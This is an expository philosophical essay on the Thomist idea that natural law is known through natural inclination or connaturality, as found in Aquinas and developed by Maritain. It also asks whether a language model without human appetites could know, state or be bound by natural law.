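# Knowledge through inclination, and whether an AI without human drives can know natural law

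## The question and the ideas it depends on

In the tradition that descends from Thomas Aquinas, natural law is a set of basic directives about what to do and what to avoid, which human beings can know by their own reason, without scripture or legislation. The directives are very general, such as to preserve life, bring up children, avoid ignorance, and not offend the people one has to live with. Thomists, the followers of Aquinas, mostly agree that people have this knowledge but disagree about how they get it. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain held that people know natural law through the inclinations of their nature rather than through concepts and reasoning. His claim bears on whether an artificial intelligence, which has no human body or appetites, could know natural law at all.

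Nearly everyone knows that small children need looking after and that adults ought to do it. Suppose that people know this because they are inclined to care for children. A language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, will state the same precept, give reasons for it and apply it to a new case. But it has no children and, as far as anyone can tell, no inclination to care for any. Perhaps it knows the precept anyway, in which case human inclinations are not the only source of that knowledge. Or perhaps it only repeats what people who do know have written. Anyone who gives the second answer has to explain what is missing, since the model's sentence may match a parent's word for word. The answer depends heavily on what is meant by "inclined", "know" and "law", which Thomists use in senses quite different from the everyday ones.

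Aquinas (1225–1274) was a Dominican friar and theologian. Viola, in *Aquinas (On Natural Law)*, finds his most mature account of natural law in questions 90 to 97 of one part of the *Summa theologiae*, a long work of theology written as questions and answers. Maritain (1882–1973) was one of the principal exponents of Thomism in the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jacques Maritain* (1997). The new natural lawyers are Germain Grisez, John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and their collaborators. NLNRAC's *Introduction to Contemporary Theories of Natural Law*, an online overview of the field, judges that their theory is inspired by Aquinas but rejects central tenets of his thought. They start from basic goods, such as life, knowledge and friendship, which *Natural Law Ethics* (1996) describes as ends that people can intelligently act for without treating them merely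 as means to something else.

### The law and the knowledge of it

In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas defines law as an ordinance of reason for the common good, made and announced by whoever has care of a community. He extends this definition to the universe, which he believes God governs. In the question *The Eternal Law*, he defines eternal law as the plan in God's wisdom that directs every act and movement to its end. Everything shares in this plan by having inclinations towards its own proper acts and ends. Human beings also share in it through their ability to understand where they are going and provide for themselves and others. *The Different Kinds of Law*, another question in the *Summa*, defines natural law as a rational creature's share in eternal law. A dog has a share too, but Aquinas calls it "law" only by likeness, because law belongs to reason.

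A law can hold for people who do not know it. In *The Natural Law*, Aquinas cites Julius Caesar's report that the Germans once saw nothing wrong with banditry. He concludes that passion, bad habits or a bad natural condition can pervert people's reason, so that they fail to recognize a law that still applies to them. A young child also has the natural law but cannot yet use it, much as a scholar cannot use his knowledge while asleep.

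However, Aquinas holds that everyone knows the most general principles of natural law, and knows them equally well. Error and exceptions arise when reason moves from these principles to particular rules. Everyone should act reasonably, for example, and it follows that people should return what others have left in their keeping. That rule holds in most cases, but it fails if the owner wants the thing back in order to attack the keeper's country. Aquinas also makes promulgation part of what law is, so he cannot completely separate a law's existence from people's knowledge of it. A law that no human being could ever know would not meet his definition. He holds that God promulgated the natural law by instilling it in human minds, so that they know it naturally.

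The Germans had the law but lacked knowledge of it. A language model, by contrast, produces correct statements of the law, but it is unclear whether they reflect any knowledge.

### Inclination

Aquinas means something much broader by "inclination" than the ordinary English sense of a felt leaning or mild wish. Matchulat (2021), in *Thomas Aquinas on Natural Inclinations*, points out that Aquinas uses the Latin words for inclination and appetite interchangeably and does not describe inclinations as felt or conscious. Matchulat finds "directedness" an especially fitting translation, and borrows it from the philosophers Mark Murphy and Alasdair MacIntyre. People can become aware of their natural inclinations, and these can give rise to felt longings, but the feeling is not part of the inclination itself.

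Aquinas writes in *Whether the appetite is a special power of the soul* that some inclination follows every form. A thing's form is whatever makes it the kind of thing it is. Fire, by its form, is inclined to rise and to produce more fire. An inclination that follows from what a thing is, regardless of what it perceives or thinks, is a natural appetite. Powers of the soul have natural appetites, as whole creatures do. In *Of The Specific Powers Of The Soul*, each power desires what suits it, so sight tends towards seeing and, by the same principle, the intellect tends towards truth. Creatures that perceive also have a second kind of appetite, which is to want things because they have perceived them and taken them to be good. Matchulat calls this cognitive desire, or cognitive appetite.

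Matchulat illustrates the difference with a dog. The dog has a natural appetite to keep itself alive by eating, which it has because it is a dog and which requires no thought about survival. When its caretaker puts out a bowl of food, the dog sees and smells the food and wants to eat it. This desire is a cognitive appetite, and here it is for something good for the dog. Then the dog smells chocolate and wants that too, because it also perceives the chocolate as good, but chocolate is bad for dogs. Cognitive appetites can go wrong like this because they follow appearances. Aquinas holds that natural appetites always aim at what is really good for the creature. Human beings have both kinds of appetite, and they also have a will, which responds to what the intellect judges good. For example, someone might judge that a new acquaintance would make a good friend and come to want the friendship.

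Aquinas's reason for considering natural appetites so reliable is theological. God gave the dog its inclinations, so to call a natural inclination wrong would be to find fault with God. Many readers will want to credit natural selection instead. Matchulat replies that Aquinas expected God to work through created causes, so the dog can have both an evolutionary history and a divine purpose. This seems right, but it shows only that the two accounts are compatible, not that the theological one is true. Matchulat himself thinks that inclinations that evolved without God would be doubtful guides to real goods. A reader who doesn't accept the theology can keep the distinction between the two appetites but needs another reason to trust the natural one.

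Inclination in this sense need not be a feeling, so showing that an AI feels nothing does not prove that it lacks inclinations. Fire, for example, has a natural inclination but feels nothing. Aquinas never considered AI, so this conclusion is an inference from his definitions. Those definitions also suggest the real difficulty, which is that a natural appetite follows from a thing's nature. Anyone who attributes one to a language model therefore has to say what the model's nature is, and whether a manufactured thing has a nature in the required sense.

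Connaturality is the fit between a subject and some good. This fit explains the appetite. A dog tends towards food because food suits its nature. The fit can also come from a person's settled character, and then it can help the person to judge. Knowledge through inclination, or through connaturality, means judging rightly because of how one is inclined, without working the answer out. Moral science, by contrast, is the reasoned and conceptual knowledge of morality, which a person may learn from books and lectures without having the virtues they describe.

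### Practical reason and its starting points

Aquinas thinks that people have one intellect with two uses. Speculative reason aims at knowing what is so, for example that chocolate poisons dogs. Practical reason directs action, for example to keep chocolate out of a dog's reach. Matchulat explains that practical cognition grasps something as good and as achievable by action, and is therefore fit to arouse a desire in the will. For Aquinas, then, practical knowledge belongs to a creature that can want things, so whether a machine has it depends on more than which truths the machine can state.

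Both uses of reason begin from self-evident principles, which a person knows to be true, without proof, on understanding their terms. The standard example in *The Natural Law* is that every whole is greater than its part, which anyone who knows what a whole and a part are can see. Some self-evident principles are evident only to people who understand their terms well enough. Aquinas counts it as self-evident that an angel does not occupy a place in the way a body does, but only to people who have understood that an angel is not a body. The first precept of practical reason, that good is to be done and pursued and evil avoided, is like the principle about wholes and parts in that everybody understands its terms.

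Aquinas bases that precept on the notion of good, which he explains as what all things desire. Applying this to AI is again an inference. If seeing the truth of the precept requires understanding "good", and understanding "good" requires some acquaintance with desire, then a being that desires nothing might use the word correctly without seeing why the precept is evident. One could reply that a being can understand the description "what all things desire" without having desires. Aquinas's text is compatible with both views.

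The intellect holds these practical principles by a lasting disposition called synderesis. It is a habit in Aquinas's sense, a settled readiness to do something. He compares it to grammar, where the habit is distinct from the sentences a speaker forms by means of it. In the same way, synderesis is the habit, and the precepts of natural law are what people hold by it. For Aquinas, "conscience" in the strict sense is the act of applying such knowledge to something one has done or is about to do. Synderesis is natural, but nobody is born with the precepts in mind. As Matchulat reads Aquinas, the disposition needs concrete experience before it yields any knowledge.

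Interpreters of Aquinas have long disagreed about what exactly the inclinations contribute. Derivationism is the view that people infer, or at least can infer, what is good for human beings from facts about human nature. Inclinationism is the view that people grasp the basic goods directly, with the help of their inclinations. The choice matters for a knower that is not human, because it seems that such a knower might make the inference if given the facts, but could not have a grasp that depends on having the inclinations.

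### How a language model is made

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, most of it by human authors. For each passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to give the fragment that came next a higher probability. After a vast number of adjustments, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including a moral argument. Further training shapes its behaviour to what the developers want. People, or other AI models working from written guidelines, compare or grade sample answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the preferred kinds of answer more likely. For mathematics and programming, the feedback often comes from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Such a model learned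 what it can say about caring for children from what people have written and from feedback on its answers, never from bringing up a child.

### Stating the law, knowing it and owing it obedience

Whether an AI can know natural law is easily confused with two other questions. One is whether it can state natural law correctly. A printed catechism does that without knowing anything. A language model can also respond to cases its developers never foresaw, so a fair test would include hard ones, such as whether to return property to an owner who wants it for a bad purpose. Testing whether the model's answers are correct still doesn't require a theory of moral knowledge, because the test concerns only its outputs.

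A system can answer questions about natural law correctly without knowing the law, as a pupil can who has learned the answers by heart. Accounts of moral knowledge disagree about whether such a system knows the law, and test results alone cannot decide between them. The answer also depends on which kind of knowledge is meant. A veterinary surgeon knows what is good for a dog better than the dog does, without sharing its inclinations, but what she knows are facts about another kind of creature. A model might conceivably know human good in that way and still not hold the precepts of natural law as directions for its own conduct.

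The remaining question is whether natural law binds the system, so that it would do wrong in breaking it. Aquinas derives *lex* (law) from *ligare* (to bind), as *The Natural Law Theory of St. Thomas Aquinas* notes. In *The Eternal Law*, he argues that human beings can impose law on one another because a command puts into another person's mind a rule that the person can then act on. They cannot impose law on the non-rational things they use, because such things do not move themselves, and whatever is done with them is the user's own act. God's eternal law does govern non-rational things, but by moving them, without their understanding any precept. If a language model is one of these things, its developers' rules would seem not to be law for it, and any wrong it is used to do would seem to be the user's. Aquinas was not writing about such machines, so this application is an inference, and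 it depends on the model not being rational. If a model could understand a precept as a precept, his reason for excluding animals and tools from human law would not apply to it.

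## Aquinas on two ways of judging and on the natural inclinations

Whether a machine could understand a precept as a precept depends on how people come to understand one. Aquinas does not explain this in any single place, so Thomists who hold that people know natural law through inclination have pieced together his answer from passages he wrote for different purposes. Some are about how virtuous people judge, others about where the precepts of natural law come from.

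### The student of ethics and the chaste person

Near the start of the *Summa*, Aquinas asks whether theology counts as wisdom. He says that wise people judge well, and that there are two ways to do so. Someone with a virtue judges rightly about it "by his very inclination towards it", while someone "learned in moral science" might judge rightly without having the virtue (translation quoted in Haldane 2024, *Aquinas and Anscombe on Connaturality and Moral Knowledge*). Theology resembles the learned person's judgement because people acquire it by study, while the wisdom that the Holy Spirit gives resembles the virtuous person's. Haldane points out that Aquinas uses the moral case only as an analogy for these two kinds of religious knowledge.

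He returns to the distinction much later in the *Summa*, when he discusses the gift of wisdom. His example this time is chastity, the virtue that brings sexual desire under reason. In the New Advent translation, a man who has learned the science of morals judges rightly about chastity "after inquiring with his reason", while a man who has the habit of chastity judges "by a kind of connaturality".

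Suppose a married man gets a late message from a colleague asking to see him while his wife is away. A student of ethics who isn't chaste can work out what the man should do. Marriage includes a promise of fidelity, the man would probably break it if he went, and nobody should knowingly set out to break such a promise, so he should say no. If the man is chaste, he also says no, but without going through these steps. He has long wanted what fidelity requires, and the invitation strikes him as one to refuse. He might explain his refusal badly if asked. Aquinas calls both judgements right and does not treat the student's as an inferior version of the chaste man's.

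The student and the chaste man may still differ when they have to act. In *The Natural Law*, Aquinas says that desire or some other passion can stop reason from applying a general principle to a particular act. So when the message arrives on his own phone, the student may fail to apply the conclusion he reached on paper. The chaste man runs less risk of this because his desires do not oppose his judgement.

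Aquinas's example of the student shows that a person can judge rightly about chastity without being chaste. The student lacks this acquired virtue, but as a human being he still has a will, natural inclinations and synderesis. Extending the example to an AI that wants nothing is a further step, which Aquinas did not take, because the example leaves open whether something with no inclinations at all could judge rightly about human good.

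Aquinas also says very little about how the chaste man's inclination produces his judgement. Haldane lists six related expressions in his works, including knowledge by affectivity, by disposition and by experience, and calls his account "rather sketchy". Belley (2002), in *L'analogie de la connaissance par connaturalité chez Jacques Maritain*, agrees that Aquinas never clearly defines this kind of knowledge, and regards his silence as a major difficulty for commentators. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whom Haldane quotes at length, held that a generous person rejects a mean action without difficulty, or never thinks of it as a possibility, and that his inclination against it is already a sort of perception that it is mean. In her view, if he then puts the judgement into words, he expresses what his rejection of the action had already expressed. This may be what Aquinas had in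 mind, but his words also fit the view that the inclination merely causes the judgement.

### From the notion of good to the precepts

Aquinas turns to the natural inclinations in the second article of *The Natural Law*, where he asks whether natural law contains one precept or many. He begins by comparing practical reason with speculative reason. The first thing anyone grasps is being, because to grasp anything is to grasp it as something that is. The first principle of all reasoning, that one cannot affirm and deny the same thing at the same time, rests on the notion of being.

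Practical reason directs action, every agent acts for an end, and an end has the character of a good. So the first precept, to do good and avoid evil, rests on the notion of good, just as the principle of non-contradiction in speculative reason rests on the notion of being. Haldane takes the precept to be the defining form of practical reasoning, more than a desire that most people happen to share, and thinks that Thomists who describe it as innate knowledge mischaracterize it. Anyone working out what to do already treats some things as worth pursuing.

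The first precept does not specify which things are good. To identify them, Aquinas argues that because good has the character of an end, reason naturally apprehends as good everything to which human beings have a natural inclination. It also apprehends these things as to be pursued, and their contraries as evils to be avoided. The Latin text on isidore.co has *ratio naturaliter apprehendit ut bona*, "reason naturally apprehends as good". Most of the later disagreement about inclination and moral knowledge is over what this phrase means.

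The precepts follow the order of the inclinations, which Aquinas sorts by how widely other things share them. Human beings, like every substance, are inclined to stay in existence as the kind of thing they are, so natural law includes whatever preserves human life or wards off threats to it. Like other animals, human beings are also inclined to mate and to bring up their young. Aquinas borrows a phrase from Roman law and includes in natural law what "nature has taught to all animals". Finally, because they are rational, human beings are inclined to know the truth about God and to live in society, so natural law also includes the precepts to avoid ignorance and not to offend one's companions.

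Aquinas holds that inclinations belong to natural law only so far as reason regulates them. He is answering the objection that some people are naturally inclined to pleasure and others to honours, so natural law would differ from person to person. He replies that reason ought to direct all of a person's inclinations. The inclination to mate, for example, does not create a precept to mate at every opportunity. On his account, reason also has an inclination of its own. Human beings are naturally inclined to act according to reason, just as fire is naturally inclined to give heat, and he equates acting according to reason with acting virtuously.

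However, many particular acts are virtuous even though nature does not at first incline people to them. People discovered by reasoning that these acts help them live well. So inclination cannot be the source of everything people know about morality, even if it is the source of the basic precepts.

The inclinations to know the truth and to live in society follow from being rational, not from having a body. So it seems a rational being of another kind could have them too, which is why Aquinas's views on angels bear on the question about AI. This conclusion about other rational beings is an inference, and it does not apply to a machine that is not rational.

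In the passage from question 91 that Matchulat quotes, Aquinas traces the inclinations of all things to the "imprint" of the eternal law. According to the course notes *Treatise on Law*, he also says in the same article that the light of natural reason, by which people tell good from evil, is the imprint of the divine light in them. So readers can appeal to this article whether they want to trace moral knowledge to inclination or to reason.

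### What everyone knows and what people can lose

In the last article of *The Natural Law*, Aquinas asks whether anything can wipe the natural law out of the human heart. He answers that people cannot lose the most general precepts as general truths, though passion can stop them from applying one to a particular act. But people can altogether lose the secondary precepts, which are like conclusions close to the general ones, because bad arguments have persuaded them or because their customs and habits are corrupt.

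McGovern, in *A Key to Understanding Natural Law in Aquinas*, explains this through synderesis. This habit is never extinguished, even in the damned, and its general judgements are never wrong. Error enters when people combine these judgements with false beliefs or apply them to particular acts. McGovern cites an example from Aquinas's discussion of a verse in the Gospel of John. Someone correctly judges that God is to be obeyed, but falsely believes that killing the apostles pleases God, and so concludes that God commands him to kill them. McGovern thinks that St Paul reasoned like this before his conversion.

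Aquinas gives the Germans, who saw nothing wrong with banditry, as his example of a whole people who lacked a secondary precept. His word is *latrocinium*, which the English version on isidore.co translates as "theft". "Banditry" seems better, since Aquinas uses a different word, *furtum*, for theft in the next article. Banditry is open robbery, which makes the Germans' failure to see anything wrong with it more striking. Aquinas took the story on trust from Julius Caesar, a Roman general writing about peoples he had fought, but his argument requires only that such a custom could exist, which is easy to believe.

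The example is a problem for anyone who explains moral knowledge by inclination alone. The Germans were human, so on Aquinas's account they had the natural inclination to live in society. Yet they failed to see that banditry is wrong, although he calls it clearly contrary to the natural law. The inclination was therefore not enough to give them the precept. A defender of knowledge through inclination can reply that such knowledge covers only the most general precepts, or that bad customs can block it. Either reply fits what Aquinas says, but the second needs an explanation of how customs block it.

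### As a person is, so the end seems

Aquinas repeatedly cites a saying from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which Matchulat translates as "as a person is, so does an end seem to him". It means that people's characters and desires affect what looks worth pursuing to them. If a shop assistant gives a customer too much change, a greedy customer sees free money where an honest one sees a mistake to put right. In a passage Haldane quotes, Aquinas writes that the mind judges what to do according to its habitual disposition, as taste judges flavours according to its own.

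This partly explains the chaste man's judgment. Commenting on Aristotle, Aquinas says that whatever fits a person's habit seems good to that person. What fits a virtue is truly good, so the virtuous person's impressions are right. But the principle also applies to bad people, since theft looks attractive to a thief. It explains why something seems good to someone, but believing that it is good requires a further reason. For virtue, that reason is that it is a good disposition.

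In *De malo* (On Evil), a set of disputed questions, Aquinas applies the saying to what people desire by nature. He asks why the will inclines towards one aspect of the good rather than another, and gives the person's disposition as one reason, quoting Aristotle in support. If the disposition that makes something seem good is natural and not under the will's control, the will prefers that thing by natural necessity. His examples are existing, living and understanding, which all human beings naturally desire.

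Matchulat treats this as a key text because in it natural inclinations affect how things seem, as acquired habits do. He has a point, and the objection about the thief has less force here, since Aquinas believes God made the natural inclinations and they are always right. However, Aquinas is explaining what the will prefers. He does not say in the passage that people know a precept because living seems good to them, and something can seem good to someone who has no idea he ought to pursue it.

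### The gap between the two groups of texts

When Aquinas writes about judging by inclination, he means people who have an acquired virtue or the gift of wisdom. Nobody is born with either. People become chaste by practice, and the gift of wisdom comes with charity, a love of God that Aquinas thinks only grace can give. Belley notes that Aquinas applies the idea chiefly to the gift rather than to moral virtue. Natural inclinations, by contrast, belong to everyone from the start. In the article that connects them with the precepts of natural law, Aquinas says that reason naturally apprehends their objects as good. He does not say how, and he does not mention connaturality or judging by inclination there. Matchulat believes that people do know the basic goods through their inclinations, but he concedes that Aquinas says little about the psychological process.

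"Naturally apprehends" could mean that the inclination leads reason to notice the good, that reason sees the good by its own light, or that reason draws an inference so easy that everyone draws it. The chastity example can't show which reading is right, partly because the chaste man is judging a particular invitation, and people may not grasp the most general precepts in the same way.

The two kinds of inclination also arise differently. A person normally becomes chaste by following good rules until he wants what they require. Reason has helped to form his desires, so unsurprisingly they can guide his judgement afterwards. Human reason did not form the natural inclinations. A Thomist can reply that God's reason did, and Matchulat stresses that for Aquinas even natural inclinations follow from God's knowledge of the creatures he makes. This would explain why the inclinations are rightly directed.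 But it does not explain how the knowledge becomes the person's own, since a dog's inclinations also come from God's knowledge and the dog knows no precepts.

A reader can still connect the two groups of texts. If an acquired inclination can help someone judge, it is reasonable to suppose that a natural one can too, and several recent interpreters have tried to show how. But they infer this from Aquinas, who never states it in these passages.

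### How later Thomists enlarged the idea

Some of the confusion comes from the word "connatural". Belley reports that, according to an index of Aquinas's works, the adjective *connaturalis* occurs 262 times and the noun *connaturalitas* only 36 times. The adjective often means that an object suits the intellect, which has nothing to do with desire. Anscombe, using a lexicon, likewise found that Aquinas mainly uses the word for what beings of a certain nature readily know. For example, material things are connatural objects of knowledge for human beings, and she supposed this is because humans are material too.

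Belley distinguishes "connatural knowledge" from "knowledge through connaturality" and complains that commentators, especially American ones, have used the two expressions interchangeably. Connatural knowledge is knowledge that the intellect is suited by its own nature to acquire, whether by insight or by reasoning. Knowledge through connaturality depends on an affective inclination towards the thing known.

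The distinction affects how one reads the article on the inclinations. If people's grasp of the basic goods is only connatural knowledge, their intellects are made to see certain practical truths, just as they are made to see that a whole is greater than its part, and this need not involve desire. If it is knowledge through connaturality, it depends partly on desire or something like it. Belley is not writing about AI, but it seems to follow that a knower with an intellect but no human appetites could more plausibly grasp the basic goods on the first reading.

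John of St Thomas, a seventeenth-century Dominican theologian, did more than any other commentator to enlarge the idea. Haldane traces the discussion back to Cajetan, another Dominican, around 1510, but considers John's *Cursus theologicus*, of about 1640, the most influential treatment. In the passages published as *John of St. Thomas on the Gifts of the Holy Spirit*, John repeats Aquinas's chastity example and, like Aquinas, applies it to the gift of wisdom. But Haldane describes him as holding that knowledge through connaturality involves recognizing by affection that God, or some effect of God, is present in the soul. John thus made Aquinas's explanation of how people judge rightly about divine things part of an account of how they experience God.

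French Dominicans took up this account in the 1920s while debating mystical experience. According to Haldane, John Dedek argued in 1961 that theologians of this period had misrepresented Aquinas by ignoring the historical setting of his writings. The idea had reached papal teaching by 1950, when Pope Pius XII wrote that, according to Aquinas, the intellect can perceive higher moral goods through a connaturality with them that is either "purely natural" or the result of grace. "Purely natural" might refer to the inclinations everyone has, but it might equally refer to virtues people acquire without grace. In the second case, the Pope was adding little to what Aquinas had said about chastity.

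Maritain came to the subject through John of St Thomas as well. In December 1912 the Dominican Réginald Garrigou-Lagrange wrote to him about knowledge "by the heart", and told him that John explained it very well in his *Cursus theologicus*.

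## Maritain's account of natural law as known through inclination

Nearly forty years after that letter, Maritain had turned knowledge "by the heart" into a theory of how everyone knows natural law. He set it out in lectures in August 1950, in the book *Man and the State* (1951), and most briefly in "On Knowledge through Connaturality", a paper he read to a society of American metaphysicians in February 1951. The paper also appears in *Natural Law: Reflections on Theory and Practice*, a later collection of his writings on the subject. In *The Range of Reason*, Maritain calls the law natural both because it expresses the normal functioning of human nature and because people know it naturally, that is, through inclination and without concepts or reasoning.

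Maritain starts from Aquinas's two ways of judging, but uses courage as his example where Aquinas used chastity. A moral philosopher may know everything about courage and be a coward. A brave man who has never read any philosophy answers a question about courage by consulting his own inclination, and Maritain thinks he knows the virtue as well as the philosopher does, "probably better". Aquinas called both judgements right but did not rank them this way. For Maritain, the intellect still judges, but the person's feelings and will guide it. He considers the result genuine knowledge, although the person may be unable to explain it or even put it into words. He admits that "knowledge" here has an analogous sense, related but not identical to its sense in the sciences.

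According to Maritain, mystics and poets also know things through inclination. Christian mystics know God through love. Plotinus and the Indian contemplatives instead experience the bare existence of the self by emptying their minds of every image and idea. A poet grasps some reality through emotion and has to express it in a work, whereas mystical experience tends towards silence. Floucat considers mysticism, poetry and the first principles of natural law the topics on which Maritain was most innovative. Grouping them together is open to objection, because a reader can accept that poets perceive something without accepting that people learn not to kill in a similar way. Maritain excludes knowledge through inclination from metaphysics, which he thinks begins from a purely intellectual intuition of being. He also thinks that offering moral feeling as philosophy only causes confusion.

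### The law and people's knowledge of it

Maritain distinguishes an "ontological" element in natural law from a "gnoseological", or epistemological, one. Hanink, in *Maritain, Connaturality, and the American Family*, explains that the ontological natural law is part of what human beings are, while the gnoseological natural law is the same law as far as they know and articulate it. The ontological element depends on ends. Every kind of thing has a normal way of functioning, which one can discover by asking what the thing is for. Human nature sets ends, and the human will ought to act in accordance with them.

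A rule can satisfy the ontological element of natural law without satisfying the gnoseological one. Suppose that human beings function badly without a weekly day of rest, and that physiologists discovered this only last year. A rule requiring the rest would fit human nature, so it would belong to natural law on the ontological side. It would not belong on the gnoseological side, because nobody had become aware of it through inclination. *Jacques Maritain and Natural Law* (2010), a series of posts on the blog Lex Christianorum, quotes the passage of the lectures in which Maritain tries to combine the two perspectives. The blogger finds the passage unclear, and it is hard to read, but its main idea seems understandable. Human nature settles which rules are right for human beings, and natural law has the force of law only as far as people know it in the appropriate way. Maritain relies here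 on Aquinas's view that a law needs promulgation.

### From inclination to precept

The process begins with what Maritain calls the essential inclinations of human nature. Some of these concern things animals also do, such as mating and looking after the young, but Maritain insists that they are still human inclinations because reason permeates them.

Maritain holds that reason changes the inclinations before a person has formed any concept, in what he calls its unconscious or preconscious life. He compares the inclinations to light passing through a crystal. The comparison doesn't explain how reason changes them, and this is the least developed part of the theory. Floucat reports that Maritain deepened it by developing the idea of a "spiritual preconscious".

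The intellect then grasps as good whatever agrees with these inclinations and as bad whatever clashes with them, without first identifying an inclination and arguing from it. *Man and the State*, in a passage Hanink quotes, also compares this to listening to a melody, with a person's abiding tendencies as the vibrating strings that produce it.

Maritain calls moral philosophy "a sort of after-knowledge" because people had discovered the moral law long before there were any philosophers. Philosophers explain and justify the rules that people already hold, and they remove distortions that have built up around them. Maritain thinks that every theory of natural law since Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, has suffered from neglecting this order. Eighteenth-century rationalists supposed that they could deduce the law like geometry and give it to legislators as a code. He notes with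 amusement that, as a result, eight or more new systems of natural law came out at every Leipzig book fair.

The precept against parricide, the killing of one's own parent, can illustrate the steps. A boy becomes attached to the father who feeds and protects him. A young animal may be attached to its parent too, but the boy also has some sense that this man is his father and that he owes him something, though he could not say what. Years later, when he stands to inherit the farm, the thought of killing his father crosses his mind. The thought clashes with these inclinations, and he judges at once that he must not do it, without arguing that people should return benefits or that the innocent have a right to life. A philosopher can supply either argument later, and can ask whether the precept still holds when a violent father attacks his son. But if somebody refuted both arguments, the son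 would not conclude that he was free to kill his father.

The example makes Maritain's theory plausible but doesn't prove it. The son might have learned the precept from his elders, or he might have reasoned too quickly to notice. Anyone who thinks, as the new natural lawyers do, that reason grasps basic goods directly could also accept the story and say that the son's attachment only drew his attention to a good, which he then grasped by reason. Maritain's theory requires the inclination to guide the judgement, and an observer can't easily tell whether it did.

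Hanink mentions two other examples that Maritain gives of knowledge by "congeniality", an expert gardener and a shrewd horse-breeder. These are surprising because a breeder does not share the nature of a horse. His feel for horses presumably comes from years of handling them. If such a feel is enough, perhaps a knower could acquire one for what suits human beings without being human. Maritain does not draw this conclusion, and a breeder is still a living creature with needs of his own, some of which horses share.

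### Three consequences

Maritain draws three consequences from the claim that people know natural law through inclination, and all of them are controversial.

On Maritain's account, natural law in the strict sense contains much less than most of its defenders suppose. It excludes positive law, which legislators make, and also genuine requirements of human nature that people know only through concepts and reasoning. Some of these requirements belong to what he calls the law of nations, or the common law of civilization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an extension of natural law to the circumstances of life in society, which has moral force because of its relation to natural law. In a passage quoted in *Jacques Maritain and Natural Law*, Maritain allows that natural law, the law of nations and positive law shade into one another imperceptibly, at least historically.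 A philosophical proof that parricide is wrong presumably does not remove that precept from natural law, since people knew it by inclination first.

This consequence applies to AI, though Maritain did not discuss it. Suppose a system correctly worked out every precept from facts about human beings. Its conclusions would be true, but on Maritain's account it would not know them as natural law, because it had not reached them through inclination. This is partly a matter of definition, and it does not show that the system's conclusions are less reliable than a person's or less useful to someone who needs advice.

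The second consequence is that nobody can demonstrate the precepts of natural law. Outside philosophy, people cannot justify their most basic moral beliefs, and Maritain takes this as a sign that the beliefs are natural and therefore especially valid. This seems a poor sign, since people also cannot justify their prejudices and may hold them just as firmly. At most, Maritain can say that the lack of a justification does not count against a belief that has the right origin. Some critics doubt that such a belief is knowledge at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites the philosopher Kai Nielsen, who objected in 1959 that connatural knowledge is obscure and quite unlike what people ordinarily call knowledge. Scrandis (2015), in *Maritain's Theory of Natural Law*, is more sympathetic and credits Maritain with seeking objectivity for the precepts, but he too calls this kind of knowledge controversial.

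Maritain's third consequence is that God's reason alone makes the natural law and causes people to know it, by creating human nature with the inclinations through which they learn it. Human reason only receives the law. For Maritain, this is why the natural law binds people in conscience, and why human laws that apply it can too. Several later Thomists think he misreads Aquinas here by giving human reason too small a role.

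The theory also has an internal difficulty. Maritain has said that reason, in its preconscious life, permeates the inclinations. This must be human reason, so human reason does seem to help make the law known. He could answer that he excludes only conceptual reasoning, and most of what he writes fits this answer. But then he cannot also say that God's reason is the only reason at work. A reader who does not believe in God has a further problem with the third consequence, because the theory relies on it to guarantee that the inclinations point the right way.

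### One self-evident principle and a long history

Maritain thinks the only practical knowledge that all people naturally and infallibly share is that they must do good and avoid evil. This principle is self-evident because of the concepts in it, so it is an exception to his rule about inclination. He calls it the preamble to natural law, not the law itself. The law consists of the things to do and not to do that follow from the principle, and people can make every kind of mistake about these. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that critics have called the first principle vacuous. Maritain can accept much of this criticism because he relies on the inclinations to supply the content.

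Maritain's position suggests that a being with concepts but no human inclinations might understand "good" and "evil" well enough to see that one should do good and avoid evil. It would not learn from this that children need care or that killing one's father is evil. This is an inference from Maritain's text, and it leaves aside the earlier doubt about whether someone can understand "good" without wanting anything.

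Since people know the rest of the law through inclination, and inclinations develop or emerge in the course of history, Maritain expects moral knowledge to grow. In the lectures he says that it first took the form of social patterns and not personal judgements. He calls the most ancient of these "dynamic schemes". They are very general, and *Jacques Maritain and Natural Law* lists his examples:

- taking a human life is not like taking an animal's life
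- the family group has to follow some fixed pattern
- sexual intercourse has to stay within some limits
- people are bound to "look at the Invisible"
- people are bound to live together under certain rules and prohibitions

Maritain believes that anthropologists have found these schemes everywhere, and that human customs vary so much because peoples fill in the schemes differently. One society might leave its aged parents to die in a hard winter, while another feeds them to the end. Both may hold that children have fixed duties to their parents but disagree about what those duties are. He can therefore admit moral disagreement without giving up a universal law.

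The schemes are so general that they settle very little, as the blogger rightly says. Almost any society will have some limits on sexual intercourse, and the scheme does not determine which limits are good. Maritain's account therefore depends heavily on how knowledge of natural law later develops. He thinks reason becomes less confused about the oldest rules, and people become aware, through inclination, of further and higher ones. His main example is the rights of man. Ancient and medieval thinkers concentrated on what people owe to others, and the rights of the person came fully to light only in the eighteenth century. Maritain attributes this change to moral and social experience, which set free inclinations that people already had. He also blames the philosophers of the time for bad theories about these rights and for neglecting duties.

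Maritain calls the progress of moral conscience the most unquestionable case of progress in human history, a bold claim five years after the Second World War. He means progress in what people know, and they can know better than their ancestors while behaving worse. But people can also lose moral knowledge, as Aquinas held about the secondary precepts. The blogger, a self-described amateur, complains that Maritain takes progress for granted and leaves no need for grace. The first criticism seems justified, because the theory doesn't explain why good inclinations should emerge faster than bad ones.

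### Agreement on rights without agreement on reasons

Maritain thought he had seen his view confirmed in practice. After the war he for a time led the French delegation to UNESCO, the United Nations body for education and culture, while the UN was preparing the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Man and the State* he recalls that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a draft list of rights. The Catholic Herald quotes their explanation: "we agree on these rights providing we are not asked why."

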